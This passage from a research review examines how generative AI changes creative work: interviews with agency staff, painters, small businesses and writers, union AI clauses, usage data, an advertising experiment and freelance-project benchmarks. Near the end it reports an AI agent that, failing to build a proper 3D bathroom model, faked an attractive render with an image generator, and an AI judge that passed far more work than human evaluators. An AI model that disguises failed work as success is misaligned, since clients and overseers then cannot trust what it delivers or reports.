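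Vintar and colleagues say that their results support the hypothesis only weakly, and the example of the dress suggests one reason. Several people already shared credit for commissioned work before AI, and a single scale from human to machine leaves out the client.

An ethnomethodologist would find the way people defend their role worth studying in itself, because it shows what counts as competent work in their trade. Clarke and Joffe's interviews are good evidence of that. To find out how much of the writing or retouching AI did, a researcher would need the prompts, the rejected drafts and the final version, and ideally would also have watched the copywriter work.

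The interviews are also from mid-2024, when most people used these tools one prompt at a time. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's agent Codex, reports that by June 2026 intensive users were managing several streams of AI work at once and spending more of their effort on delegating work, supervising it and combining the results. Going back and forth over a single phrase has probably become a smaller part of the job and deciding what to hand over a larger one, which gives some support to Clarke and Joffe's choice of subject.

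### What they recommend

Clarke and Joffe want software that lets people give AI more detailed roles and shows what everyone with a say in the work needs from it. An agency and its client could agree on rules for the brand's voice, such as that it should be friendly, more professional on LinkedIn than on TikTok, and never humorous if the brand sells financial services. AI would check each draft and show both sides how far the draft departed from the rules. Clarke and Joffe suggest building the rules into the model's training, though most agencies would find it much easier to put them in a prompt.

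This could have spared the copywriter much trouble with the grocery chain's lawyers. It would also give AI part of the release work, reducing the human effort they emphasise. Some human effort would remain, because someone would still have to decide whether a mild pun breaks a rule against humour.

The advice to managers is to stop treating a copied voice or a set of image prompts as a solved problem, and to hire and train people who are good at adapting them to clients' expectations. Those people may not fit existing job titles or the usual division between junior and senior.

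Clarke and Joffe see some merit in treating AI as a junior assistant, but they also see a problem for training beginners. Senior creative workers learn on the job to judge taste and style and to anticipate what a client will dislike. The creative director who rejected the try-hard Generation Z copy relied on that kind of experience. If agencies give the first drafts to a chatbot, they will have to find another way for beginners to gain that experience.

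## Other studies of creative workers and their conditions

Over five months, Clarke and Joffe interviewed people who still had agency jobs. Their study can't show whether the division of labour they found lasted, or what happened to anyone's pay. Researchers who studied painters, small businesses, writers and game developers describe much the same delegating and correcting. Some of these researchers followed people for longer or heard more about money, and their findings are less reassuring.

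### Seventeen painters over five years

For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed the same group of Chinese digital painters every year from 2021 to 2025. Digital painters use software such as Photoshop to make illustrations, concept designs and art for games and animation. Seventeen people joined the study, eleven of them professionals and six hobbyists. Fourteen gave interviews in 2025, and thirteen took part in all five years. The researchers asked the same questions each year, so they could compare the answers directly instead of relying on painters in 2025 to remember what they had thought in 2022.

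In 2021 the painters knew AI mainly from retouching features and apps that made avatars, and one treated it as a toy. By 2022 image generators that follow a written description had spread, and many of the painters were hostile. One said that her drawing of a forest came from somewhere she had been, with its own light and air, while AI only worked out what a forest statistically looks like. Others worried about ownership. A professional illustrator said that if AI could borrow from her drawings without her permission, it was stealing her future opportunities.

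By 2024 the same illustrator was using AI to make backgrounds in a few minutes. Other painters used it for colour schemes, reference pictures or rough sketches to show clients. They still chose among the results, corrected them and took responsibility for the finished picture. This is close to what Clarke and Joffe found in agencies, but the yearly interviews also show how painters came to work this way. One painter felt out of touch in 2022 because colleagues kept posting AI drafts in their group chat. By 2024 he said he had no choice but to use AI, since it could finish in a minute what took him ten days. He still believed his own work looked better but no longer thought this mattered. Hobbyists had no clients or deadlines, so they found it easier to keep refusing to use AI.

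In 2025 some painters set new limits on how they used AI. A hobbyist always sketched by hand, let AI fill in the base colours, then fixed the mistakes and finished the details herself. A professional used AI for backgrounds and sometimes for a rough layout, but never for a character's face. She said that if AI designed the face, she would feel she was "just approving someone else's work".

A better model might not make the mistakes in the cotton flowers that Clarke and Joffe's photo retoucher had to fix, but it wouldn't change how this painter feels about faces. Her limit could therefore remain after AI's faults are fixed, provided her clients will pay for it, whereas the hobbyist with the four-step method doesn't have to persuade any clients.

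Other painters hadn't found an arrangement they were happy with. Six of the 14 were tired of how polished and alike AI pictures had become. A design student who had called AI images "visual gibberish" in 2022 now saw tools do in fifteen seconds what he had spent years learning, and didn't know where he fitted in.

### What happened to the painters' pay

Meng and colleagues interviewed 14 painters in 2025, and five reported shrinking salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment. The paper counts these together, so we can't tell how many people had lost a job. Layoffs came up in the interviews, but the paper doesn't quote anyone describing one. Participants could ask the researchers to remove sensitive passages, which may partly explain this.

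The illustrator who used AI for backgrounds gave the clearest account of how the value of her work had fallen. Her company had once considered one concept drawing a week fast. With AI she could make three or four a day, or 15 to 20 in a five-day week, for about the same money, so she earned a fifteenth to a twentieth as much per drawing. Clients also felt free to ask for more options and revisions because she was fast anyway. She still had work and roughly the same income, so a count of lost jobs would leave her out. It might include other illustrators, if the people getting more drawings from her needed fewer from anyone else.

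In 2022, a game artist at a large company felt safe because his studio depended on composition, mood and a consistent story, which he thought AI couldn't manage. By 2025 he had left stable company work and changed his mind. He said that when employers compare three minutes of AI with a month of an artist's time, salary is the first thing to change. He had been earning about 7,000 yuan, and he knew of people still in the industry whose employers offered half that and expected them to make up the difference with AI.

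His story needs some caution. An earlier paper about the same group, Meng, Chen and colleagues' *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), lists him as having left the study after 2022 but also quotes him from 2025. The two papers disagree about how many people took part in some years, and they report the same remarks in different words. Translation from Chinese could explain the wording, but not why his remark about half pay appears only in the later paper. Both papers report that five people had worse pay or prospects, so that figure is better evidence than any single quotation. Pay can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and the researchers had no comparison group.

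In the earlier paper's yearly questionnaire, the painters rated their attitude to using AI in creative work on a scale from 0 to 10. The average fell from 2.2 in 2021 to 1.2 in 2022, then rose to 5.1 in 2023 and 8.1 in 2024, and was 7.6 in 2025. So the painters were on average very positive about using AI in the same year that five of them reported worse pay or prospects, which a survey of attitudes alone would have missed.

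In 2025 the professionals also seemed less worried than the hobbyists that AI would reduce demand for artists (about 2.5 versus nearly 4). But Meng and colleagues compared five professionals with three hobbyists. They chose people with complete answers and a stable professional status, which would have excluded a painter who had given up professional work because there was too little of it.

### Making a draft fit to send

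For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people from 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Only six of the businesses were in creative work or media. The others included shops, a law firm and financial consultancies, but people there also wrote pitches, made pictures and prepared documents for clients. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells generative AI. They chose people who already used such tools for work at least three times a week, so the sample left out anyone who had tried AI and given it up.

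Drafting was rarely the hard part for these users. A financial consultant said that AI had cut some two-hour tasks to 30 or 40 minutes. Turning a draft into something the users could defend to a client took more care. Abdulhamid and colleagues call this release work.

Much of this work was checking AI's answers. A partner in the law firm told staff to treat them as a starting point and then go back to the legislation itself. The firm's librarian checked with the official gazette and the government printers whether parliament had changed the law. A sales manager clicked on the sources ChatGPT had given and got only error pages. The answer seemed right, but the manager still had to find real sources in case a client questioned it. Some people also ruled out certain uses. The head of research at a printing and design firm would let AI analyse the accounts but never make a financial decision.

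Workers also took care over tone. One advocate wanted to tell a client that his fees were four months late without sounding rude, so she asked AI for wordings and adjusted them. A sales manager with dyslexia liked ChatGPT's professional English but edited each message until it sounded like their own.

Release work resembles articulation work, the fitting together of tasks and people, and can overlap with it. Release work concerns one piece of work that is about to leave the firm. It is needed because somebody outside may challenge the result, and one person can do all of it. For example, a freelance copywriter who spends an hour checking every claim in an AI-drafted brochure is doing release work, but has no colleagues to coordinate. If the check takes longer than planned and a producer has to move the printer's booking, moving the booking is articulation work. The law firm's librarian was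 doing both, because colleagues had arranged the check as a shared routine.

The distinction helps predict which human work will remain. An AI agent could move the printer's booking once it had access to the calendar. It could also do much of the checking. The dead links date from 2023, and current systems can find and open sources. But a client may still want a particular person to take responsibility for the brochure, however good the software is. Some release work would then remain, though it might take five minutes instead of an hour.

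Nobody timed the release work in this study. The consultant checked every answer before using it, but it isn't clear whether the 30 or 40 minutes included the checking. If they did, checking could be the largest part of the task, even though the whole task had become much shorter.

#### When AI doesn't know the place

Some drafts failed because AI tools had too little information about Kenya or Nigeria. The head of an outdoor recreation company found that a voice tool could pronounce "London" and "Everest" but had trouble with local names. The same person asked an image generator for a Black man on a hike and got what they called "a black face and white man's hair". A generated picture of a Kenyan landscape had snow in it. The founder of an IT company cloned a voice and got a British or American accent. Staff at the law firm asked for the creation story of the Meru, a people of central Kenya,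 and received a different version each time they questioned the answer.

People dealt with these failures by naming the exact mountain in the prompt, rewriting the text in their own voice, or trying another tool. A Nigerian business consultant with a weekly radio programme asked ChatGPT for topics and then looked for real examples from the Hausa-speaking community. The outdoor company instead gave up on one tool after paying for it for a month, because it decided the tool wasn't ready for the local market.

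How much work AI leaves for people can therefore depend on where the client is. An agency in London might have accepted a generated picture that an agency in Nairobi would have had to redo. This could protect some work for Kenyan illustrators and voice actors for a while, but it also means a small Kenyan business gets less for its subscription. These were failures of 2023 tools, and image and voice generators have improved a great deal since.

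Missing local knowledge is part of a wider problem. For *Context Collapse*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professionals recruited in the United States and Canada, including graphic designers and an animator. They found that AI tools often failed to take account of the user's particular work, which left users with more to do. Even a tool with detailed information about Canada may have none about what a client in Toronto rejected last month.

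#### Owners who do it themselves

Twelve of the 27 people in Kenya and Nigeria owned or had founded their business. They didn't have to worry that an employer would replace them, and they could keep the time they saved. One used AI to help write a proposal in a field he hardly knew, and believed he had contributed far more than people with experience. He resembled the generalists in Agrawal and colleagues' model, who can do new work once AI supplies the skill they lack. Another participant, who trained people in the power sector, warned that someone who uses AI outside their own field can't check what it produces.

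The interviews don't cover the people these owners might otherwise have hired. An owner who can write a decent leaflet with ChatGPT may stop paying a copywriter, or may produce a leaflet that nobody would have commissioned. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask what the business used to buy.

### Writers who see a rival, a collaborator or both

Interviews can show that people have mixed feelings about AI, but not whether those feelings go with different ways of working. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 people in the United States who wrote for a living, including journalists, copywriters, technical writers and authors. The researchers asked how far each person saw AI as a rival and how far as a collaborator, then sorted them into four groups.

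| How they saw AI | Writers | How they compared |
|---|---|---|
| Both rival and collaborator | 146 | Put the most effort into keeping up their skills |
| Mainly a collaborator | 108 | Rated their own productivity highest and were the most satisfied |
| Mainly a rival | 84 | No clear difference from the last group in productivity or satisfaction |
| Neither | 65 | The group used for comparison |

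The group sizes don't show how common each view is among writers, because Varanasi and colleagues deliberately recruited people with positive and negative opinions. Three groups fitted the data slightly better than four, but the researchers kept four to include every combination of high and low.

Still, many writers saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator, which makes sense if a copywriter can draft with ChatGPT and also lose a client to it. Poets and authors were more likely to see AI mainly as a rival, while technical writers and editors of search-engine copy were more likely to see it as a collaborator.

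Varanasi and colleagues conclude that writers need high levels of both rivalry and collaboration with AI, but their survey doesn't establish this because everyone answered only once. Seeing AI as a rival may push people to practise, but people who already care about their skills may also be quicker to feel threatened. The survey measured how much effort people said they now put into developing skills, not how well they wrote, and the four groups didn't differ reliably in their effort on writing skills. Views of AI, together with age, sex and education, accounted for only about 6.5 per cent of the variation in overall effort.

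The written comments give more detail about the division of labour. An editor in advertising and public relations said that writers drafted with AI and he then gave the copy some human flair. He thought he was almost putting in more effort than before. Others had stopped trying to learn things they were bad at, since AI could do those things for them. That saves time now, but it could leave them unable to judge whether AI has done the work well.

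An agency required a contract copywriter to use AI, which took over some of the central ideas. The copywriter had much less room for creative input than five years earlier and no longer put the same energy into the work. In Gilbert's terms, this is low-discretion augmentation. A survey of employment would have recorded no loss, because the copywriter still had a contract.

Like the agency interviews, the survey missed people who had already lost their writing work, because the researchers looked for people who worked full-time in a writing field.

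### The same pattern in games

Studies of game development give some further support for the idea that people have to revise what AI makes. *Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies of studios, classrooms, online forums and a game jam, an event where people build a game in a very short time. It found no evidence of AI producing material that could go into a finished game without human revision. AI saved time mainly on early ideas and prototypes, and some art teams found it didn't speed up work on finished backgrounds at all. Developers also feared for their jobs. More than half the studies had medium to strong weaknesses in their methods, and all ten predate the agents of late 2026, so they are poor evidence of how much revision a game needs today.

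AI could also change how people on a team deal with each other. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration*, worked with 20 game writers and visual designers in South Korea. A writer describes a character and a designer turns the description into a picture, which often takes several rounds of explanation. The participants thought AI could help each side understand the other and make these exchanges less stressful, but they also worried that they would talk to each other less. If so, AI would take over some of the articulation work that researchers often give as a reason for needing people.

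### Who decides what AI does

Few of the people in these studies decided alone how to divide work between themselves and AI. The painter with the group chat gave in to using AI partly because his colleagues already were. In 2024, another painter's client asked whether her team used it for concept sketches, as if that were already normal. In Clarke and Joffe's interviews and in Adobe's, clients' rules kept AI out of finished work. Clients can evidently push artists toward AI or away from it, and artists who depend on them have to comply.

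Writers' views of AI are also linked to their employers' policies. Among the writers who saw AI as both rival and collaborator, 59 per cent said their workplace encouraged its use, while 71 per cent of those who saw it as neither had no workplace policy on AI. Some writers may like AI because their employer promotes it, and others may have looked for an employer that does, so we shouldn't treat a writer's opinion of AI as purely personal.

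These findings support part of the labour process objection, that a description of skilful work can leave out who owns the tools and who keeps the savings. A researcher could describe in detail how the Chinese illustrator worked out a way to use AI for backgrounds while keeping up the quality of her drawings, and never mention that her employer and clients got nearly all the extra output. The agency copywriter's experience is close to Braverman's account of managers who separate planning from execution, except that the agency chose to have AI do some of the planning.

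The objection fits other cases less well. Nobody ordered the owners in Kenya and Nigeria to use AI, and they kept the benefit, at least until clients began to expect lower fees or faster delivery. Some of the painters felt pressure from colleagues to use AI before any manager insisted on it. Five painters with worse pay or prospects are a reason to ask who gains from AI, but they can't show whether the industry employs fewer artists.

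Freelancers often have even less control. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (Imteyaz, Muller and colleagues, 2026) reports on design workshops held in 2024 with 27 freelancers, including designers, writers and software developers. The participants wanted "auxiliary AI", the researchers' term for AI that helps a group of freelancers work together but leaves the direction to them. They feared that AI would reproduce their work without credit. They also have to supply their own software and training and bear risks that an employer would normally carry. A freelancer checking an AI draft has no librarian to ask and is not paid for the checking if the client agrees only to a fixed fee.

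Pay, contracts and autonomy can also change separately, so it helps to ask workers about each, as in the CREAATIF survey of UK creative workers. An illustrator might earn the same fee as before but sign a contract that lets the client train a model on the pictures. Another might keep all the rights but lose the freedom to decide what to draw. Both would still have their jobs and might describe AI as a useful assistant.

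### What unions bargained for

Unions can set some of these terms in advance. After the 2023 Hollywood strikes, the Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA both won contract terms on AI. Those contracts ran until mid-2026, so they show what the unions chose to fight for first but aren't a guide to the latest rates or wording.

The 2023 writers' contract let writers use AI if the studio agreed, but the studio couldn't require them to use software such as ChatGPT. The studio had to tell writers if any material it gave them was AI-generated. AI couldn't count as a writer, and the studio couldn't use AI text to reduce a writer's credit.

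Under the contract, a screenwriter hired to make a studio's rough AI-generated script usable was entitled to pay and credit as if that script didn't exist. Without this rule, the studio could call the job a rewrite, pay the lower rate and give the writer a smaller credit. The studio could still save time, but it had less reason to generate a bad first draft just to make the human work cheaper. An illustrator who gets a small fee for correcting the fingers on a generated picture has no such protection.

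These clauses left open how many writers a studio would hire. A separate part of the same contract set a minimum number of writers for many television series. It didn't mention AI, but it limited how far a studio could shrink the team if AI made each writer faster.

SAG-AFTRA's contract set rules for digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. A studio needed the performer's consent and had to give a reasonably specific description of what the replica would do. If the performer helped make the replica and the studio used it in the same film for scenes the performer would otherwise have acted, the studio had to pay for the days the acting would have taken. For a replica made from existing recordings, the studio had to negotiate a fee. A studio that wanted to use a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one had to notify the union and give it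 a chance to bargain.

Suppose an actor agrees to let a replica do three days of their work and still gets paid for those days. This would usually be called replacement, because the actor isn't needed on set, but the terms matter more to the actor than the label. Thomas Burt, the voice-over artist whose client cloned his voice, had no choice about the cloning and was not paid for it.

People still have to apply these rules to each production, deciding whether "a scene in a bar" is specific enough and how many days an actor would have needed for scenes that never took place. Ethnomethodologists study decisions of this kind, which a union representative and a producer may make very differently.

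The contract also covers only the people the union represents. If the replica saves three days of filming, the make-up artist and the camera assistant may lose three days' work, and the performers' contract gives them no share of the actor's fee.

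## Usage records, team experiments and tests of whole projects

Interviews and surveys depend on what people remember and choose to say, but a software company can count how many times a writer sent a draft back. Researchers can also record teams as they work, or give AI a whole commission and ask people to judge the result.

### How Anthropic sorts conversations

The Economic Index is Anthropic's regular study of how people use its AI system, Claude. The company has Claude analyse anonymised transcripts and sorts the conversations into five types, which it groups as automation or augmentation.

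Two types of conversation count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user sets a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user mostly reports results, such as error messages, until the task works. The three types of augmentation are revising a piece together, asking Claude to explain something, and asking it to comment on one's own work. A copywriter who takes Claude's first version of a product description is therefore automating, but would be augmenting if they asked for three rewrites.

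The first report, in February 2025, put augmentation at 57 per cent. Anthropic's later series (2026) puts it at 56 per cent in January 2025 and shows how it changed over that year.

| Data from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations, included in automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

These figures cover Claude's website and apps. Anthropic thinks the underlying trend is towards automation, and that new features such as file creation and memory may explain the autumn move back to augmentation. It's hard to be confident about either claim, because there are only three readings and the product kept changing.

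Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude through an API, and most of that use is automated. For example, a retailer's system might send Claude ten thousand product names and store the descriptions it writes. The website figures don't include API use.

Anthropic's labels describe the conversation, not who is responsible for the work. If a copywriter accepts Claude's first draft and then spends an hour rewriting it in Word, Anthropic would count this as automation, although it is augmentation by the definitions used here. If another copywriter asks for ten revisions and publishes the last one unread, Anthropic would count that as augmentation.

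### One blog post, two ways of working

In June 2026 Anthropic compared ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office work, with Claude Code, an agent for programmers that can work through the files on a user's computer. When people produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median session had one human prompt, although people were asking for similar things.

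Anthropic also scored how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, and about two-thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. Claude Code sessions used Anthropic's most capable models far more often, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations using the mid-range model, Sonnet.

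This makes the share of augmentation hard to interpret. If writers can go from 13 rounds to one by opening a different program, the share depends partly on which program they open. It could fall as more people use agents, even if the drafts are no better.

The finding could also mean that much of the correcting in chat is avoidable, which would weaken the case that this work will protect jobs. But there are other explanations. People who write blog posts in Claude Code may be programmers describing software that is already on their computer, so Claude has most of the facts it needs. They may have saved instructions about style, or spent an hour on that one prompt. They could also correct the finished file by hand, which wouldn't add a prompt to the session.

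### What the records miss

A usage record covers only what happens in the session. If the copywriter in Clarke and Joffe's study had used Claude for the grocery chain's case study, Anthropic could have counted his prompts, but it couldn't have seen a strategist object to the argument or the chain's lawyers strike out a paragraph. If he had passed on the lawyers' comments, they would have looked like another round of prompts from the same user. The record also wouldn't show whether the client published the piece, or whether the agency would once have paid a freelancer to write it.

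Anthropic doesn't know for certain what job a user has. It matches each conversation to the occupation that usually does that kind of task, so a baker who writes an advertisement may appear in the data as a marketing manager. In work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations, users took about one and a half times as many turns as in those matched to the worst-paid third, and Claude also produced more per turn. Anthropic suggests that this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it, because people stay involved. But if the baker used to pay an agency for advertisements, the agency has lost that work even though the baker stays involved.

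Another reason for care is that more than 80 per cent of the conversations that produced creative writing were personal, and most of those were for fan fiction, poetry and invented worlds. Only 13 per cent were for work, mainly short video scripts, screenplays and speeches. Marketing content and blog posts were about 80 per cent work-related, so they are more useful for studying paid writing.

Anthropic also linked the records of about 9,700 users to a survey. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. The company left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so the survey would have missed a writer who had lost all her clients and cancelled her subscription.

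### Advertisements made with a human or an AI partner

Users choose how to work with Claude, so usage records can't show what difference an AI partner makes. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) assigned partners at random. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States and gave them 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. 976 people worked with another participant, and 1,258 with an AI agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

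Both partners could chat, edit the words, and choose a stock picture or generate a new one. The AI could do everything a person could except submit the finished advertisement. The researchers didn't tell participants until the end whether their partner was a person or an AI, but almost 95 per cent of those who had an AI partner and answered the question about it recognised that it was an AI.

People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human partner and made 73 per cent fewer edits to the text themselves. Their messages were more often about the task, such as a request for a picture of a professional at a desk. More of the messages between human partners were social, such as apologies for a coffee break or words of encouragement.

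The AI partners wrote 58 per cent of the text on average, while human partners necessarily averaged 50. When a participant praised the AI's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the next few minutes. Ju and Aral think people were discovering what the AI could do and then giving it more of the writing. That fits what Clarke and Joffe heard in agencies, but here the researchers recorded it as it happened. The share of text doesn't measure each partner's share of the judgement, though, because someone who rejects four headlines and accepts the fifth may not have typed any of it.

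#### How much they made

People with an AI partner submitted 50 per cent more advertisements each. Separate raters scored the text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and the pictures about 0.1 points lower.

The experiment was about collaboration, but it also provides evidence for replacement. Its totals imply that a person with AI made roughly 5.8 advertisements and a pair of people roughly 7.7, or just under 4 each. If the same were true in an agency, an employer who replaced pairs with individuals using AI would need about a third fewer people to make the same number of advertisements. Ju and Aral call the AI a partial substitute for another human collaborator, and suggest that managers could use it to increase output without hiring proportionally more people.

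Nobody in the experiment worked alone, which makes the 50 per cent gain difficult to interpret. In the pairs without AI, two strangers had to agree on a picture and both confirm each advertisement before submitting it. Someone working alone without AI might have made as many advertisements as a person with AI, or far fewer. Some of the apparent gain from AI could therefore be time saved by not having to coordinate with another person.

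The text from people with AI partners was also more alike. Ju and Aral measured this across hundreds of people all advertising the same report with the same model, so a single agency might not notice it in its own work, though its clients might if a competitor's campaign sounded the same.

#### How the advertisements performed

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X in early 2025. X displayed them about 4.9 million times, and people clicked 7,546 times. The researchers found no clear difference between the two kinds of team in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people spent reading the report. The results are compatible with anything from about 6 per cent fewer clicks for the AI teams' advertisements to 4 per cent more, so a large difference in click rates is unlikely.

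Campaigns as a whole performed about the same whether people had an AI or a human partner, but Ju and Aral still argue that AI improved performance through better text. Advertisements got about 3.5 per cent more clicks for each extra point that raters gave their text. The AI teams' text scored 0.3 points higher, which would amount to about 1 per cent more clicks. However, Ju and Aral randomised the partners, not the quality of the text, and people who wrote better text may also have made better advertisements in other ways.

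The same problem affects their advice to keep messages to an AI partner focused on the task. People who did so made more and better advertisements, while friendly chat was associated with higher output only when both partners were human. Businesslike instructions might work better with AI, or people who were good at the task might have had less reason to chat.

The participants were members of the public using a model that is now old, and the result for pictures is probably weak evidence about current image generators. They also had no client who could send an advertisement back.

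### Projects from start to finish

A freelance commission is a harder test for AI, because the client is buying finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for real clients. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. An AI agent receives the brief and the client's files and must produce everything the brief requires.

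Three trained evaluators then compare the AI's work with the professional's. They decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned work and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects that pass. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

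The projects cover 23 categories of work, and eight of these come under "Design and Creative" on Upwork, the freelance site whose system the researchers used:

- video and animation
- graphic and editorial design
- presentation design
- branding and logos
- art and illustration
- audio and music
- product design
- game and virtual-reality art

Many people would also count interior design and game development, which Upwork lists elsewhere, as creative. The categories differ in size, and video, graphic design and audio are among the largest, so the creative share of projects isn't necessarily a third. The overall score also includes engineering models and data analysis, so it isn't a success rate for creative work.

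The researchers left out copywriting, marketing and photography. They excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, which made them uninformative as a test. A score for all creative freelancing might therefore be higher because it would include writing, but it would also include photography, which requires someone to be there in person.

#### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

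In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced passing work on 2.5 per cent of projects. Many of the failures were obvious. Nearly 18 per cent of AI deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and failures also included eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes.

*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, the research organisation that developed the test with Scale AI, reports a score of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the newer model of that name had reached 41.3 per cent by November.

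The increase came from more generous test conditions as well as better models. In the original test, the agents spent an average of $2.34 on each project. By July the testers allowed them up to 24 hours, more than thirty professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The cause of the increase hardly matters to a freelancer's client, who can pay for the extra computing too.

In 41.3 per cent of projects, AI got from the brief to an acceptable result without a person correcting anything on the way, which weakens any claim that AI output always needs human repair. Clarke and Joffe's conclusion that the work "cannot be accomplished by technology alone" is hard to maintain for the production stage of those projects. Even in 2025, when few projects succeeded, most of the successes were creative, including logos, sound effects for a retro game and a pair of Halloween advertisements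 for Facebook.

Freelancers could also lose a lot of work to a system that fails most of the time. Suppose a client has ten projects that would cost $600 each, or $6,000 in total. The client tries AI on all of them at $50 each, accepts four results and hires freelancers for the other six. The client pays $4,100 in total, and the freelancers lose 40 per cent of their income from this client.

The saving is $190 per project before the client has checked anything. If the projects cost $200 each, the saving falls to $30, which checking could easily use up. In the original test, evaluators took about 11 minutes per project, but they could compare the work with the professional's version, which a client trying to avoid paying a professional won't have.

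Long projects, such as an illustration commission that takes a week, aren't necessarily safer from replacement by AI than short ones. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude appears to succeed less often as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a human needed increased. According to the Center for AI Safety, AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it struggles to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

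### Somebody has already written the brief

Each project in the test begins after the client has worked out what to ask for. The professionals who did the original jobs supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them about anything unclear or missing. The researchers also rewrote every brief under the same three headings and rejected any project that needed information from elsewhere. People did this articulation work before the AI started.

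The researchers also excluded work that requires a team or a conversation with the client, and they instructed the agents not to ask questions. An account manager who took a brief from a supermarket without asking anything would probably produce the wrong campaign. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that even an AI with a perfect score might do worse than people at the work they excluded.

The set-up can also be unfair to AI. A freelancer may have revised the work after two rounds of comments from the client, whereas the agent gets none. One sentence of feedback might have been enough to fix some of its failures. The score therefore measures how often AI can complete a project without human help after the brief, but not how much help it would need with the others.

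This missing work probably protects an agency's account managers more than a freelance animator, whom the client pays mainly for the animation. Strong bundles protect workers in a similar way in Garicano, Li and Wu's model.

The evaluators also had to imagine a reasonable client, and a freelancer's actual client may want something different. The grocery chain's lawyers, for example, might reject a case study that most companies would happily publish. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gave Fable 5.2 a much more open request, asking for the most impressive thing it could make for his newsletter's readers. It produced a video with a twist ending from that one prompt. Mollick thought the video was about as good as a human expert's, though almost any excellent video would have met his request.

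In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that their colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design. They marked the results as they would mark an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Every result would still have had to be revised or rejected.

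For the graphic, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style, but its chart held too much information to read easily. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. The job required knowing what to leave out for Epoch's readers, which the examples didn't show well enough.

A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that neither of these newer models met Epoch's standard for employees. This is compatible with Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent on freelance projects, because the tasks and judges were different. Epoch's staff know exactly what they want from their own work, and may be stricter than an evaluator who imagines a reasonable client.

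### Whether AI can do the checking

If AI could also check and repair its own work, much of the labour that workplace researchers describe would disappear. The Remote Labor Index has tested this in two ways, with different results.

One approach was to add a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the budget is spent. The Center for AI Safety says this improves the results. The agents therefore now do some of the repairs that a designer would have done in 2024, before any person sees the work.

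The other was to have an AI judge decide whether the finished work was acceptable. The testers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' rate, then had it judge work from two newer models.

| Model | Human evaluators accepted | AI judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, this means that people accepted 15 of the 240 projects and the AI judge accepted about 43. Even if those 43 included all 15 that people accepted, the other 28 or so were projects people had rejected, so a client who relied on the judge would have received more bad work than good.

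In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model with no surface textures, so it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and compare it with the picture. An AI judge that can't use the software well won't do that.

The results came out in July 2026, before Fable 5.2, and newer models are better at using software. Imperfect checking can also save labour. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order even though its scores were far too high, so a client could use a similar judge to rank ten designs and look only at the top three.

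But the mistakes are also getting harder to find. A fault such as a video being only eight seconds long is obvious to anyone. The engagement ring that Fable 5 redesigned in the July test looked much better than earlier attempts, and the testers had to look closely to see that the prongs were crude. As obvious faults disappear, a client may need less time to check most work but more expertise to check it properly. That could leave some well-paid checking for experienced jewellers but little work for the juniors who used to draw the first version.

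Epoch's staff removed one task from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and they now partly automate that step in their daily work. If they eventually stop checking each chart, they will also save the time spent on checking.

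## Evidence on jobs, pay and demand for creative work

A company that uses a chatbot to write its product descriptions may spend hours correcting them, but the freelancer who used to write them has still lost the work. Asking how people organise their work, instead of whether AI replaces them, doesn't help this freelancer much. The question of who loses paid work because of AI, and how much, is clear, and economists have a standard way of trying to answer it.

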